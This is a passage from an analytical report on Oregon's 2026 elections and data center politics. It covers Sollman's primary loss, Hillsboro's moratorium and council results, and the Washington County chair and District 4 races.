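| Oregon League of Conservation Voters | $50,000 | Clean energy policy and SB 1586 |

The strike-pay bill, SB 916, passed in 2025 and lets striking public employees collect unemployment benefits. Sollman said labor groups had explicitly threatened to seek payback if she opposed it. The SEIU also sent nearly 100 volunteers to knock on doors for Muñoz, who is one of its members. The teachers' union gave much of its help as paid canvassing. The union objected to SB 1555, a failed bill that would have changed how the state calculates what its schools need. Sollman described the bill as a way to get better data on funding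 gaps, but the union considered it a betrayal.

Of the three, only the League of Conservation Voters had a grievance that plainly included land and data centers. It broke with Sollman abruptly, having scored her voting record at 91 percent in 2025 and named her its "Unsung Hero" of 2023. Its director, Lindsey Scholten, told Willamette Week that Sollman had done great things on plastics but was too often a roadblock on climate and clean energy, and cited SB 1586 as an example.

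Organized labor was divided over Sollman. Ironworkers and other building trades, whose members construct data centers, continued to support her, according to OPB's *Nearly 100 Democrats vie for party’s nomination in legislative races* (2026). So did both of Oregon's U.S. senators. The Senate Democrats' political action committee spent more than $200,000 to defend her, and an organizer on Muñoz's side said Sollman's supporters outspent them two to one.

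### Why Sollman lost

Willamette Week's headline credited a "data center backlash", and the best evidence for this comes from Sollman. She said she knocked on 2,700 doors during the campaign and that constituents overwhelmingly wanted to talk about data centers. By her account, some longtime supporters asked why she loved data centers, and nobody brought up her vote on strike pay or her school funding bill. Her account is strong evidence because she had every reason to prefer another explanation, and she largely blamed the strike-pay vote when she spoke to VanderHart.

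Her two accounts are compatible, since the unions and voters had different reasons to want her out. Many of Sollman's constituents opposed strike pay, so a campaign about it might have helped her. Data centers gave her opponents a much better issue. But what voters said at the door isn't independent of the campaign, since many had presumably been seeing its advertisements for weeks.

Representative Daniel Nguyen's result in the same primary suggests that supporting SB 1586 was not enough to make a candidate lose. Nguyen, of Lake Oswego, also sponsored the bill and also faced a challenger from the left, a teacher backed by the Oregon Education Association. But he had voted for strike pay, and the SEIU continued to support him. He won more than 72 percent of the vote. Lake Oswego is some distance from the farmland in question, so the comparison is imperfect.

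Juan Carlos González, then a Metro councilor, praised the 373-acre compromise in Sollman's February announcement for balancing immediate needs with a regional jobs strategy. But in May he won the presidency of the Metro Council, and Willamette Week listed him among the candidates who had made opposition to data centers a central issue. Apparently a politician could support the amended bill and still win over voters who disliked the industry, at least if no well-funded opponent spent weeks attacking that support.

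Muñoz probably needed both the data center issue and the unions to win. It is hard to see what besides data centers would have turned so many of Sollman's supporters against her, and far fewer voters would have heard the case without the unions. Muñoz won by fewer than 800 votes, so a somewhat weaker effect from either could have changed the result. Saying that data centers "decided" the race is therefore defensible only if it doesn't mean they did so alone.

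### Tammy Carpenter's primary in House District 27

The other contest was for the open seat in House District 27, which covers West Slope, Cedar Hills and much of Beaverton. Ken Helm, a Democrat with a reputation for expertise in land use, was retiring. Tammy Carpenter, an anesthesiologist and school board member who later joined the lawsuit over the tax breaks, ran against Ashley Hartmeier-Prigg, a Beaverton city councilor. Carpenter had lost to Helm in 2022. In *WW’s May 2026 Endorsements* (2026), Willamette Week backed her this time, arguing that the legislature would benefit from a left-wing presence.

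Carpenter led by 4.4 percentage points when she declared victory two days after the primary, according to Willamette Week's *Myrna Muñoz Unseats Sen. Janeen Sollman in Key Democratic Primary* (2026). During the campaign, she and Myrna Muñoz had signed a petition for a pause on data center construction, Mesh reported in *How One Candidate ‘Stepped In It’ With Trade Unions*. Over the summer, Carpenter announced that four Democratic legislators, including Lesly Muñoz, who had once signed on to SB 1586, would propose a statewide moratorium on new data centers in the 2027 session.

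News From The States attributed both primary victories in large part to the candidates' opposition to data centers. Carpenter's win is useful evidence because her opponent, unlike Muñoz's, was not a senator who had angered the unions over strike pay. But Carpenter is also a democratic socialist who ran against a more conventional Democrat, and she said the real fight was "between the 1% and the 99%". A voter could have chosen her for those politics and barely thought about data centers.

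### The November results

Muñoz and Carpenter both "easily won" in November, OPB reported. Muñoz defeated the Republican Harold Hutchison, whose chances had been poor from the start. Registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans in Senate District 15 by more than 11,000. Many Oregonians belong to neither party, but voting patterns also favored Democrats. *State Legislative Election Watch*, a newsletter, rated the district "Harris+25" because Kamala Harris had carried it by 25 points in the 2024 presidential election. The first count on the night of the May primary had about 6,400 Democratic votes and 2,300 Republican ones.

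Carpenter's district was considered at least as safe for Democrats, and Willamette Week had called it "deep blue" before the primary. Almost any Democratic nominee, including Sollman or Hartmeier-Prigg, would have won either seat in November. The general election therefore provides little evidence of how voters in these districts as a whole felt about data centers.

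## Hillsboro's halt on new data centers and its city council election

According to the City of Hillsboro, the city council told staff in April 2026 to schedule a public work session to discuss ways to pause data center development and the local tax-break policy. This was weeks before voters turned against Sollman in the primary, and before The Oregonian reported on the tax breaks lasting into the 2050s, so neither can have prompted the session. Both probably increased attendance when the council held the session on June 2, which drew more than 200 people.

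### The June meetings

The session lasted over four hours. Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro residents push back on 'data center explosion'*, reported that speakers raised environmental worries but were angriest about what they saw as the council's inaction. Charolyn Concepcion calculated that the city's wage standard for enterprise zone companies came to an average of $16.62 an hour for the first three years and $20.37 for the next two. "This is not the definition of a living wage," Concepcion told the council. Data center technicians probably earn a good deal more than that, so the figures are a better measure of how little the city required than of what companies paid.

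A carpenter who gave only the name Tino said data center developers offered no local training or career development. Tino wanted companies that receive tax breaks to pay a livable wage and to hire and train local workers. The complaint was awkward for the industry's supporters, who rely heavily on construction jobs to argue for data centers.

City officials repeated that they had to approve any tax-break application that met the rules. Nicole Cook, another speaker, called this "a mentality that does not lend itself to a thriving society." Others urged the council to declare an emergency, sue the state, raise other taxes and fees on data centers or commission studies of their effects. One person shouted that Sollman's defeat should be a lesson to the councilors.

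All this came too late to stop the city from approving the tax breaks. According to the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, the city had approved all 17 applications six days earlier, and only the county's approval was still pending.

The crowd of 200 was small compared with the more than 44,000 people who voted in Hillsboro in 2024, and some of the speakers could not vote there. Chris Pinkham, a former semiconductor engineer who accused the council of betraying its constituents, lived in Beaverton. But the crowd's views were probably close to public opinion. Bartholomew cited a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their own area.

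Mayor Beach Pace was absent that night, and again on June 9 and June 16. Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro mayor’s absence looms large in heated data center discussions*, reported that she had been away for more than a month and did not respond to requests for comment. Rob Harris, the council president, said she was on a family vacation she had planned over a year earlier and had previously missed one meeting in eight years. Patrick Preston, the city's communications manager, said she had handed her duties to Harris because of "limited communication access."

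If Harris planned the trip when she said she did, she can't have planned it to avoid a dispute that began in the spring. But the city did not have to hold all of its main public discussions while she was away. The state's June 6 deadline was a reason to meet on June 2, but not to hold the follow-up a week later without her. Pace had also called the closed legal session of May 26, which City of Hillsboro's *City Council Schedules Special Meeting to Get Legal Advice* (2026) announced on May 18. Harris had presumably left before that session.

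Councilor Olivia Alcaire told Bartholomew that Pace should have joined by Zoom because "the community is upset and pissed off." Alcaire described the mayor as friendly to data centers and the technology industry. At each June meeting, several people in the audience wore T-shirts calling for Pace's recall. Bartholomew did not mention a recall petition. Pace was back at work in July.

Data centers were not on the agenda on June 16, but members of the public raised them. A resident, Simone Campbell, was criticizing social media posts by Harris and Councilor Cristian Salgado when Salgado began filming her with his phone. He said he was streaming the meeting to his council page so people would know what the public was saying. A woman in the audience said he had blown a kiss at her. The meeting video did not show this, and Salgado told the Hillsboro News-Times that he "did not intentionally blow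 a kiss to taunt anybody." The public comments became so heated that Harris ended the meeting early.

The next day, Councilor Elizabeth Case called for Salgado to resign and for the council to censure him. Harris wrote that Salgado had intentionally antagonized the community and should "evaluate his future on our city council." Alcaire thought the filming was inappropriate but expected her colleagues to judge Salgado more harshly because he is Latino. She wanted an outside expert on diversity and inclusion to lead a discussion. Salgado said people had insulted him and lied about him, and that he had only streamed a public meeting.

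It is unclear whether the council ever voted on a censure. Salgado did not resign, and he ran to keep his seat in November.

### What the council asked for on June 9

The five-hour session on June 9 was the most productive of the June meetings. Councilors agreed on a list of measures for staff to study, and the City of Hillsboro published it two days later. The list was only guidance, and each item would need another vote.

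On land use, the council wanted a separate zoning category for data centers, fewer places where the code allowed them, and a closer review of each project's effects on utilities and the environment. It also asked what steps the city would have to take to impose a moratorium.

The council had less power over tax breaks. It sets the policy for the community service fee that exempt companies pay, and it asked staff for options to change how the city spends the money. One option was a fund to help households earning less than 110 percent of the area's median income, probably more than half of the city, with their utility bills. The fund would address the complaint about electricity bills that candidates heard repeatedly while canvassing.

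But state law restricts what the fee can pay for, so the council also asked for material to use in lobbying the legislature. It wanted to discuss the wage standards, the approval process and limits on "phased applications/awards." The last item was presumably a response to deals like NTT's six overlapping exemptions, which the city had signed about six weeks earlier.

### What the moratorium bars

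At a special meeting on July 27, the council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on land use applications for data centers and battery energy storage systems, which are large banks of batteries that store electricity. No other Oregon city had imposed such a moratorium, OPB reported, though some already banned data centers in their zoning codes.

The city announced the meeting only a day ahead. Pace said this was to prevent technology companies from rushing in applications before the halt took effect. But the request to look into a moratorium had been public for almost seven weeks, so any company that followed the council had much longer warning.

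The moratorium covers new and expanded data centers that would be a "primary use" of their site. A project counts as a primary use if it exceeds any one of the thresholds in City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). The last column applies these thresholds to a hypothetical factory with 500,000 square feet of buildings, an original construction value of $400 million and 60 megawatts of electrical service.

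| Measure | Threshold | Largest data center allowed at the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 20 percent of all structures on the site | 100,000 square feet |
| Construction value | 20 percent of the original value | $80 million |
| Electrical capacity | 20 percent, or 20 megawatts, of the contracted or available service | 12 megawatts |

The wording suggests that the lower of the two electrical limits applies. If so, the 20-megawatt limit matters only on sites with more than 100 megawatts of service. Servers use a lot of electricity for the space they take up, so most companies would probably reach the electrical limit before the floor-area limit.

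SB 1586 had set no such limit on "accessory" data centers, and Harris had warned about that omission in February. Five months later, he voted for a moratorium that limited them to a fifth of the site. However, the thresholds restrict only size and would not address his other worry, that a manufacturer could rent out its servers.

Existing data centers can keep operating, and projects whose developers applied before July 27 can go ahead. OPB reported that at least seven such projects were under construction or in the permitting process. The website Data Center Maps listed 35 existing data centers, while the city counted 18 sites.

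The moratorium also leaves the 17 tax-break approvals in place. It could delay companies that had a tax break but had not yet applied to build, most likely those with vacant land. A delay of several months would make little difference to NTT, whose first exemption begins in 2036. A company replacing servers inside an existing data center would probably not need a land use application.

Some coverage overstated the halt. Dunne (2026) said in *Just say no to data centers*, a program on the Oregon radio station KLCC, that the council had routinely approved data centers for years and had now voted to stop all new construction. In fact, city staff had approved those projects without a council vote, and construction of projects already in the pipeline could continue. Still, the council's attitude had changed. It had let staff handle these projects for years, and no member now voted against stopping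 new ones.

### Objections to the moratorium

Most of the residents who testified on July 27 supported the moratorium. The Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the Westside Economic Alliance and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers opposed it. The building trades had also sided with the industry when they backed Sollman.

Jen Little, a vice president of the chamber, argued that data centers were critical infrastructure and that the city should first finish its normal planning process, consult the businesses affected, and wait for the governor's data center advisory council to complete its work. The complaint about consultation has some merit because the city gave a day's notice. But the council had already discussed data centers at three public work sessions in June and July, and a longer notice period would have defeated the purpose of the halt.

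Portland General Electric and green energy advocates asked the council to leave battery storage out of the moratorium. Adam Capage of Renewable Northwest said that the batteries supported affordable and resilient electric service in Hillsboro. Harris and Salgado accepted that batteries were different from data centers, although developers often build the two together. They voted to include batteries so that staff could study both. Including batteries is probably the hardest part of the moratorium to justify, since few residents seem to have been angry about them and a shortage of storage could worsen the strain on the power grid.

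In *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026), the City of Hillsboro said its legal findings identified enough open questions about data centers and batteries to justify taking time to study them, but did not conclude that either harms the local economy or environment. The city also said that evidence from other places did not prove the same effects would occur in Hillsboro. Opponents of data centers might have wanted a stronger finding, but a cautious one is easier to defend in court.

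### From staff review to public hearings

The moratorium was meant to give the city time to rewrite its zoning code, which allowed data centers in most industrial zones. In a few zones, the code capped the share of land they could occupy or allowed them only as an accessory to another use, according to an April slide presentation by Dias (2026), the city's zone manager. Existing sites ranged from 3.5 to 95 acres, and companies had begun to construct multistory buildings and to build on previously developed land as well as open ground.

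In July the council agreed to replace staff review with the public hearings that Kipperlyn Sinclair had been asking for. At a hearing, residents can question a project in front of the officials deciding on it, who must then vote on the record.

Officials at a hearing normally have to apply the standards in the code, as staff did, so they can't reject a project just because it is unpopular. If a data center meets every standard, a hearing may only make its approval slower and more public. The standards the council writes into the code are therefore at least as important as who makes the decision.

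The city divided this work into two phases. For 2026, it planned to define data centers as a separate land use, decide which zones would allow them, and require developers to confirm that utilities could serve a site before applying. The City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026) leaves design standards, such as building heights, buffers and green building requirements, for winter and spring 2027. The city wanted to finish its economic and environmental studies first so that the standards would survive a legal challenge.

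The schedule for the first phase was tight. State law requires a Planning Commission hearing before the council can change the code. The commission discussed the changes on August 12, and staff expected to release the draft only 24 hours before that meeting. The hearing followed two weeks later. A summary on Govly, a government contracting website, suggests that the draft included limits on acreage. The city moved staff from other projects to meet the schedule and warned that this might delay planned changes to the housing code.

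In October the council unanimously approved rules on where data centers and battery storage could operate and how developers had to seek approval, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). The rules did not ban data centers, and the city had said it wanted to allow them "in strategic ways" that would support local employers with industrial and other living-wage jobs. A chip company that wanted its own servers would fit that description much better than a developer building a data center to rent out.

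In July the council also paused new Strategic Investment Program (SIP) agreements for 180 days. This pause was separate from the moratorium and less restrictive, because councilors could already refuse those agreements case by case. The council did signal to companies that had lost access to enterprise zone exemptions that they should not expect a SIP agreement during the pause. Counting from July, the pause would end between late December 2026 and late January 2027, around the time the new councilors take office. The city's published plan for 2027 covers the enterprise zone and the community service fee but does not mention the SIP.

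### The vote on an extension

The moratorium was due to expire on November 24, and the council scheduled a vote on extending it for November 17, two weeks after the election. The City of Hillsboro has consistently said that an extension could last up to six months, and The Portland Focal gives the same maximum under state law, with an end date in late May 2027. OPB reported in July that the council could add only 120 days, which would run to March 24, 2027. The city's figure is more likely to be right. City Attorney Chad Jacobs had told the council that state law limited moratoriums to 120 days, and OPB may have assumed that this limit also applied to the extension.

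The outcome of the vote is unclear. In early December, the city's project page still said that the council "could" extend the moratorium, but that wording dated from before the vote, and staff may not have updated it. An extension seems likely because the council had voted unanimously for both the moratorium and the October rules and had planned months of further work.

If the council let the moratorium lapse, companies could apply again from late November under the new rules. They would have fewer sites to choose from and, if the October rules included what the council had agreed in July, would face a public hearing. They would not yet have to meet the design and environmental standards due in 2027. An extension would prevent companies from applying before those standards took effect, as they had hurried to act before the state's pause on tax breaks.

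### Three council seats

Candidates for the council had to file between July 6 and August 21, while these events were under way. City of Hillsboro's *City Council Election Filing Period Begins July 6* (2026) lists the three seats on the ballot. Salgado, who was appointed to the council in 2025, was the only incumbent running for the council, seeking a full term in Ward 1. Sinclair could have sought another term in Ward 2 but ran for the county commission, and Alcaire, in Ward 3, had reached the city's limit of two consecutive elected terms.

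The seats belong to wards, but the whole city appears to vote on each one. In 2024, Harris received 22,363 votes in a two-person race for a Ward 3 seat, about half of all ballots cast in Hillsboro, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Beach Pace Will Be Hillsboro’s 51st Mayor, 3 New Councilors Elected* (2024). The three Seeds of Change candidates had good reason to campaign together, since they were asking the same people for their votes.

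Nine candidates ran for the three seats. The Portland Focal's *Progressive Slate Wins All Three Hillsboro City Council Races* (2026) gives these results for Ward 1, from tallies a week after the election:

| Candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Diana Jackson (Seeds of Change) | 44.83% |
| Luis Garcia | 24.66% |
| Cristian Salgado (incumbent) | 16.09% |
| Sarah Marugg | 13.77% |

The 20-point lead was too large for the remaining ballots to overturn, although these results were not certified. Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell won the other two seats, which Sinclair and Alcaire were giving up. OPB called all three victories decisive.

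Jackson won with 45 percent of the vote, which was enough because the council race had no runoff. One of her opponents, Salgado, had voted for the moratorium, so the other 55 percent can't all be counted as support for data centers. Salgado finished third despite being an incumbent, but data centers are only one possible reason. Voters had never elected him, and he may have been best known in 2026 for filming a constituent at a council meeting.

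### The Seeds of Change campaign

Jackson is a single mother who works for a nonprofit public defense firm and serves on the board of her union local. She also sat on the city's Planning Commission, so she presumably took part in its August review of the new data center rules. OPB's *Data centers, ICE and the DSA* (2026) reports that she said at a Democratic Party event in September that many elected officials were there to "champion the corporations" and wealthy people who did not pay their fair share. She said a data center was going up near her children's school.

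The slate's shared platform opposed large corporate tax breaks and unrestrained data center development. Its other main themes were housing and affordability. The members described their alliance as loose. In a joint statement after the election, they credited "a wave of community support more powerful than corporate interests and big donors."

Data centers were less prominent in some campaign material. The home page of Diana Jackson's campaign website for Hillsboro City Council lists four priorities: housing, land use, addiction treatment and the protection of immigrants in a sanctuary city. Under land use, Jackson promises to protect farmland and the urban growth boundary and to build an economy that "doesn't depend on a single industry." That could refer to data centers, but the page does not mention them by name.

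The future of Hillsboro Airport was another issue. A New York company had proposed hangars for private jets there, and Jackson was the only planning commissioner to abstain from the vote to approve them. The company later withdrew the proposal, but people expected it to return. Though unrelated to data centers, the dispute raised the same suspicion that the city put wealthy companies before its residents.

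The Washington County Democrats supported the slate even though the council seats are nonpartisan. OPB reported that the party's progressive candidates across the county shared fliers, social media posts and events, and that they had "ample support from labor unions" and other progressive groups. Chambers of commerce and public safety unions backed many of their opponents. Jackson described her campaign on her website as "powered by neighbors, not big money." That may fairly describe her donors, but it doesn't mention the help she had from a well-organized party.

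Delgado said the result showed that residents "recognize that their government does not support them" and that it supports very rich companies instead. The result was a sharp change from two years earlier, when Pace became mayor with 72 percent of the vote and one council candidate ran unopposed. Critics told OPB that the county's new progressive officeholders lacked the experience to handle the region's largest problems.

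### The council from January 2027

Jackson, Delgado and Russell will take their seats in January 2027. Pace and the three councilors elected in 2024 have two years left.

| Seat | Before the election | From January 2027 | Term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Beach Pace | Beach Pace | January 2029 |
| Ward 1 | Saba Anvery | Saba Anvery | January 2029 |
| Ward 1 | Cristian Salgado | **Diana Jackson** | January 2031 |
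| Ward 2 | Elizabeth Case | Elizabeth Case | January 2029 |
| Ward 3 | Rob Harris | Rob Harris | January 2029 |
| Wards 2 and 3, one seat each | Kipperlyn Sinclair and Olivia Alcaire | **Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell** | January 2031 |

Sinclair's move to the county commission does not create a vacancy, because her council seat was one of the three on the ballot. The slate will hold three of the six council seats, or three of seven if the mayor is counted, so it will need one more vote to pass anything.

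Although the slate swept its races, replacing Sinclair and Alcaire with Delgado and Russell may not change many council votes on data centers. Sinclair was already the council's most determined critic of data centers and had joined a lawsuit against the city. Alcaire had complained publicly that the mayor was too friendly to the industry. Salgado's seat is therefore the most likely gain for the industry's opponents.

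A fourth vote should be easiest to find on zoning, because Anvery, Case and Harris were all on the council when it voted unanimously for the moratorium and the October rules. It could be harder to find one on tax breaks. Anvery worked at Intel when he was elected, and Case, who owns a marketing firm, praised the growth that had made Hillsboro "the economic engine of the state." Harris supported SB 1586 despite his reservations. All three might want to preserve incentives for manufacturers, though this background doesn't show how they would vote on data centers in particular.

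The new council will have to settle this soon. The city plans to revise its enterprise zone policy and its community service fee in winter and spring 2027. It says the zone expires on June 30, 2028, a year later than the plaintiffs in the lawsuit say. If the city is right, the zone will last several months beyond the end of the state's pause, which will probably come in fall 2027. During those months, data centers could apply for new three-year exemptions without a vote to renew the zone, under whatever local policy the council has adopted by then.

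## The county commission races

Hillsboro's 120-day moratorium on data center applications applied only within the city. Nafisa Fai, a county commissioner running for chair, wanted the county to adopt one too. Her fellow commissioners, including her opponent Pam Treece, did not support the idea, according to OPB's *Nafisa Fai elected as Washington County chair following razor-thin race* (2026). On September 1, 2026, five weeks after Hillsboro's vote, the commission decided not to go ahead with a moratorium.

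### The moratorium the county turned down

On August 25, commissioners discussed a temporary halt on new data centers in unincorporated urban areas, according to Govly's meeting summary, *Washington County Board of Commissioners PM Worksession, part 2 08/25/26 (Part 2)* (2026). Those areas include Aloha, in Fai's district. A halt would have given the county time to write rules on the industry's effects on the environment and infrastructure. OPB describes Fai's proposal as county-wide, but the county has no zoning power inside cities.

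The county's land use code had no specific guidelines for data centers, Megaw reported, and the county would have had to approve any application that met the general criteria. Commissioners wanted more facts before acting. They also worried about the demands on staff and about where the county's authority ended and the cities' began, so they left the question to a later session.

The facts presented on September 1 made a moratorium look less urgent. About 93 percent of the county's 410,900 unincorporated acres are rural, and the rules there do not allow data centers. Of the remaining roughly 29,000 acres, only land in certain industrial zones qualifies. Only eight parcels met the criteria. All eight were already developed, and no company had applied to build a data center. Hillsboro's July update, by contrast, listed 23 data center sites on 570 acres, seven of them still under construction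 or in permitting.

Instead of a moratorium, the commissioners agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging the public's concerns, and described the result as a "de facto moratorium." That overstated the resolution's effect, because a resolution can't stop an application that meets the code. The shortage of land was almost the only thing limiting new data centers, and it would have limited them without a resolution.

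The commission later passed a firmer version. According to KBND's *Washington County Data Centers Resolution*, a report from a central Oregon radio station, the commissioners opposed large data centers in unincorporated areas and the use of tax incentives to attract them. They also supported communities that had adopted moratoriums, although they had just declined to adopt one themselves.

The statement on tax incentives is potentially the more useful part of the resolution, because the commission has little land to protect from data centers but does vote on Strategic Investment Program agreements. A commissioner who had supported the resolution would find it awkward to vote for such an agreement with a data center. However, the resolution doesn't bind future votes, and it came months after city and county staff had approved the 17 enterprise zone exemptions in Hillsboro without a commission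 vote.

### Would a formal halt have changed much?

A county moratorium would probably have had little effect, at least in its first four months. Megaw reported that an Oregon government must give 45 days' notice of a public hearing before it considers a moratorium, so the county could not have acted before about October 16. A 120-day halt beginning then would have lasted until mid-February 2027, unless the commission extended it. Nobody was known to be preparing the applications it would have blocked, which would have been for land already in use.

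(Hillsboro announced its July meeting to the public only a day ahead, so the 45 days presumably refer to a formal notice to the state. The city's timetable fits that reading, since 48 days passed between the council's request to look into a moratorium and its vote.)

The best argument for a halt was that data centers can sometimes be built on developed land. Companies had begun to do this in Hillsboro, and the owner of one of the eight parcels could in principle clear it and do the same. KBND's statement that there was "no undeveloped land" for a data center in unincorporated areas doesn't rule this out. A moratorium would have prevented it for a few months. But no applications were waiting, so the commission could also have prevented it permanently by changing its code at an ordinary pace.

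Most opponents worried more about farmland near Hillsboro, which a county moratorium would also have done little to protect. The county's rules already kept data centers off rural land. If the legislature or Metro moved the urban growth boundary, Hillsboro would probably annex the new industrial land, and the city's zoning would then apply.

Other local governments without data center applications differed on whether a moratorium was worth pursuing. Neighboring Clackamas County had only one known data center, which Siemens ran on its own campus, and had received no applications for another. Its commissioners still indicated in August that they would vote on a moratorium, according to OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026), and the county had begun the process by September. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a data center ban but did not adopt a formal moratorium,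 and Tigard told its staff to stop work on the issue.

Washington County arguably had more reason than Clackamas to take the precaution. State planners count Washington County among Oregon's three main growth markets for data centers, along with Central Oregon and the Umatilla Basin. But the growth was in Hillsboro, which already had a moratorium.

The refusal probably had a greater effect on the campaign than it had in practice. Two months before the election, it showed voters a clear difference between two Democratic commissioners who had served together for almost six years.

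### Fai and Treece

Fai came to the United States from Somalia as a child refugee and worked in public health before she was elected to the commission in 2020 as its first member of color. Treece, a former teacher, won her seat in 2018 by defeating an incumbent commissioner, which nobody had done in more than 30 years. She had also been an executive at Pacific Power, an electric utility, and at the Westside Economic Alliance, according to OPB's *Commission races test progressive strength in Washington County* (2026). The alliance is one of the business groups that opposed Hillsboro's moratorium in July.

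In May, the two candidates sounded fairly close on land use. Fai told Bartholomew that the county should protect its soils, but that it was also home to "world-class companies that drive innovation and opportunity" and did not have to choose between the two. Treece also wanted to balance farmland and growth, and promised to work closely with the cities and Metro to do so. They differed more on immigration enforcement. Both opposed the Trump administration's crackdown, but Fai pressed the county to do more, while Treece stressed that local officials had limited power over federal agents.

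By the fall, the candidates' differences on data centers were clearer. Fai, who had proposed the moratorium, and Kipperlyn Sinclair, who was running in District 4, said they would put residents ahead of large corporations. Treece and Steve Callaway, Sinclair's opponent, said they would help people with the cost of living by encouraging economic growth and bringing in jobs, according to OPB's *Pam Treece leading in race for Washington County Chair* (2026). Treece was not defending data centers in particular, but she was asking voters to trust business growth when many of them were angry about what the largest businesses had received.

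The two campaigns drew on different sources of money:

| | Nafisa Fai | Pam Treece |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from January to early May | About $127,000 | Over $150,000 |
| Raised from the May primary to October 27 | Just over $182,000 | Over $275,000 |
| Large contributions before the primary | AFSCME, a public employees' union, $15,000; SEIU Local 49, $10,000 | Local 48 electricians' union, $25,000; Nike co-founder Phil Knight, $20,000 |
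| Large contributions after the primary | AFSCME, $25,000 | Columbia Sportswear chief executive Tim Boyle, $40,000; Washington County Chamber of Commerce, $25,000; Las Vegas executive Jeff Swickard, $25,000 |

Treece raised at least $425,000 over the two periods and Fai about $309,000, not counting contributions from the last days before the primary. None of the large contributors in the table is a data center company. But the chamber had opposed Hillsboro's moratorium, and electricians are among the workers who benefit most from data center construction.

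Endorsements split along similar lines. Former Governor John Kitzhaber, Jane Fonda's climate political action committee, the county Democratic Party and public employee unions supported Fai. Treece had the support of firefighters' and police unions, several mayors, two Metro councilors and both of the other district commissioners, Jason Snider and Jerry Willey. If Fai won, she would chair a commission whose continuing members had all backed her opponent.

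Fai finished first in the May primary with 39 percent of the vote. Treece had 33 percent, and the Republican, Jenny Kamprath, had 27 percent. The primary came three months before the commission discussed a moratorium, so Fai's proposal can't explain her lead. Fai and Treece then had to win over Kamprath's voters, who had more reason to prefer Treece, the more moderate of the two.

### Harrington's resignation

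Kathryn Harrington, the chair, had decided to retire instead of seeking a third term. She endorsed Treece and gave Treece's campaign $10,000. In September, Harrington raised her middle finger at Fai during a public meeting and then resigned. Treece condemned the gesture, returned the money and removed the endorsement from her website.

Harrington was due to leave within months, so her resignation changed little for the county. It was more troublesome for Treece, who was running as the stable and experienced leader she said the county needed. "We've been through a lot of chaos," Treece told OPB in October. Harrington, who had been her most prominent supporter on the commission, had caused much of the recent chaos. Harrington had also faced complaints, four years earlier and again in 2026, that she bullied county staff.

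In October, Fai's campaign was also caught up in a scandal, over an upside-down American flag. Neither episode involved data centers, but the race was so close that either could have affected the result.

### The count and the recount threshold

Treece led on election night by nearly 5,000 votes. Fai overtook her a week later as the county counted more ballots, and Fai's lead grew slowly until the county certified the result.

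| Results as of | Leader | Lead in votes | Shares of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 8 p.m. | Treece | 4,870 | Treece 51.8%, Fai 47.3% |
| November 12 | Fai | 363 | |
| November 20 | Fai | 699 | Fai 49.69%, Treece 49.38% |
| November 30 (certified) | Fai | 745 | |

The first results covered about 108,000 votes, judging by Treece's lead and the percentages. By November 20 the total was about 225,000, so Fai must have won the ballots counted in between by roughly 52 percent to 47. Myrna Muñoz also came from behind in May, when progressive voters also tended to return their ballots late.

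Oregon law requires an automatic recount when the difference between two candidates is less than a fifth of 1 percent of the vote, or 0.2 percent. OPB's *Still neck-and-neck, Washington County chair’s race may be headed for a recount* (2026) reported on November 20 that the gap was just outside that limit. The calculation is simple enough:

1. Fai's lead of 699 votes was 0.31 percent of the total, which gives a total of about 225,000.
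2. A fifth of 1 percent of 225,000 is 450 votes.
3. The certified lead of 745 votes was therefore about 295 votes too large for an automatic recount.

If about 150 people had voted for Treece instead of Fai, the race would have gone to a recount. If 373 had, or about one voter in 600, Treece would have won, because each switch changes the gap by two votes. The lead of 363 votes on November 12 was almost certainly small enough for a recount, but the decision depended on the final tally. Treece conceded the day the results were certified.

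Fai's share of the vote rose by nearly 11 percentage points between the primary and November, and Treece's by more than 16. If the same people had voted both times, about three-fifths of Kamprath's voters would have gone to Treece. This is only a rough guide, because the November electorate was presumably much larger. But it suggests that Fai won because she started ahead and gained enough support to stay ahead, and that the fall campaign did not produce a surge toward her among people who had voted in May.

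OPB called the result a sign of growing representation in Oregon's most diverse county, where Fai will be the first Black and first Muslim chair. The result was much weaker evidence of the direction voters want for the county, because almost exactly half of them chose a candidate backed by the chamber of commerce over one who had proposed a data center moratorium.

### Sinclair and Callaway

The candidates in the District 4 race differed more clearly on data centers. The district runs from Hillsboro, where the data centers are, through Forest Grove, North Plains and Banks to the county's northwest corner, and includes a lot of farmland. Sinclair and Callaway advanced from a six-candidate primary.

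Callaway, a former teacher and principal, was mayor of Hillsboro from 2017 to 2025, according to News in the Grove's *Steve Callaway seeks Washington County District 4 seat* (2026). He had also been president of the city council and of the League of Oregon Cities. This experience would usually help a candidate for county commissioner, but in 2026 it connected him directly to the city's tax breaks, because he was on the council when it renewed the enterprise zone in 2017.

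His general answer to voters was that growth would bring jobs, which was also the purpose of the program. His part in the program is easier to defend than his opponents usually acknowledged. The zone already existed when he became mayor, it was open to manufacturers as well as data centers, and few people in 2017 could have predicted how much computing power AI would require. He had also left office more than a year before city staff signed the contracts that run into the 2050s. But the council he led renewed the program for 10 years, the tax breaks grew a great deal in that time, and he had eight years as mayor to ask whether the city was still getting a good deal.

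Sinclair's campaign website, Kipperlyn Sinclair for Commissioner, says that "corporate data center sprawl" raises utility costs and drains money from schools. She promises to end tax breaks for data centers and to keep the centers off prime farmland. The site links to a petition for a moratorium and to a page about the lawsuit she had joined. Sinclair says she was the only Hillsboro councilor to testify against SB 1586, the bill to open farmland to industry.

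The website also accuses Callaway of lobbying on SB 4, a 2023 law, "to restrict public process, authorize land condemnation, and eliminate appeals." The law was meant to attract semiconductor factories, and it temporarily let the governor bring land inside urban growth boundaries. So the accusation is more about farmland and public hearings than data centers, though by 2026 many voters probably saw these as one issue.

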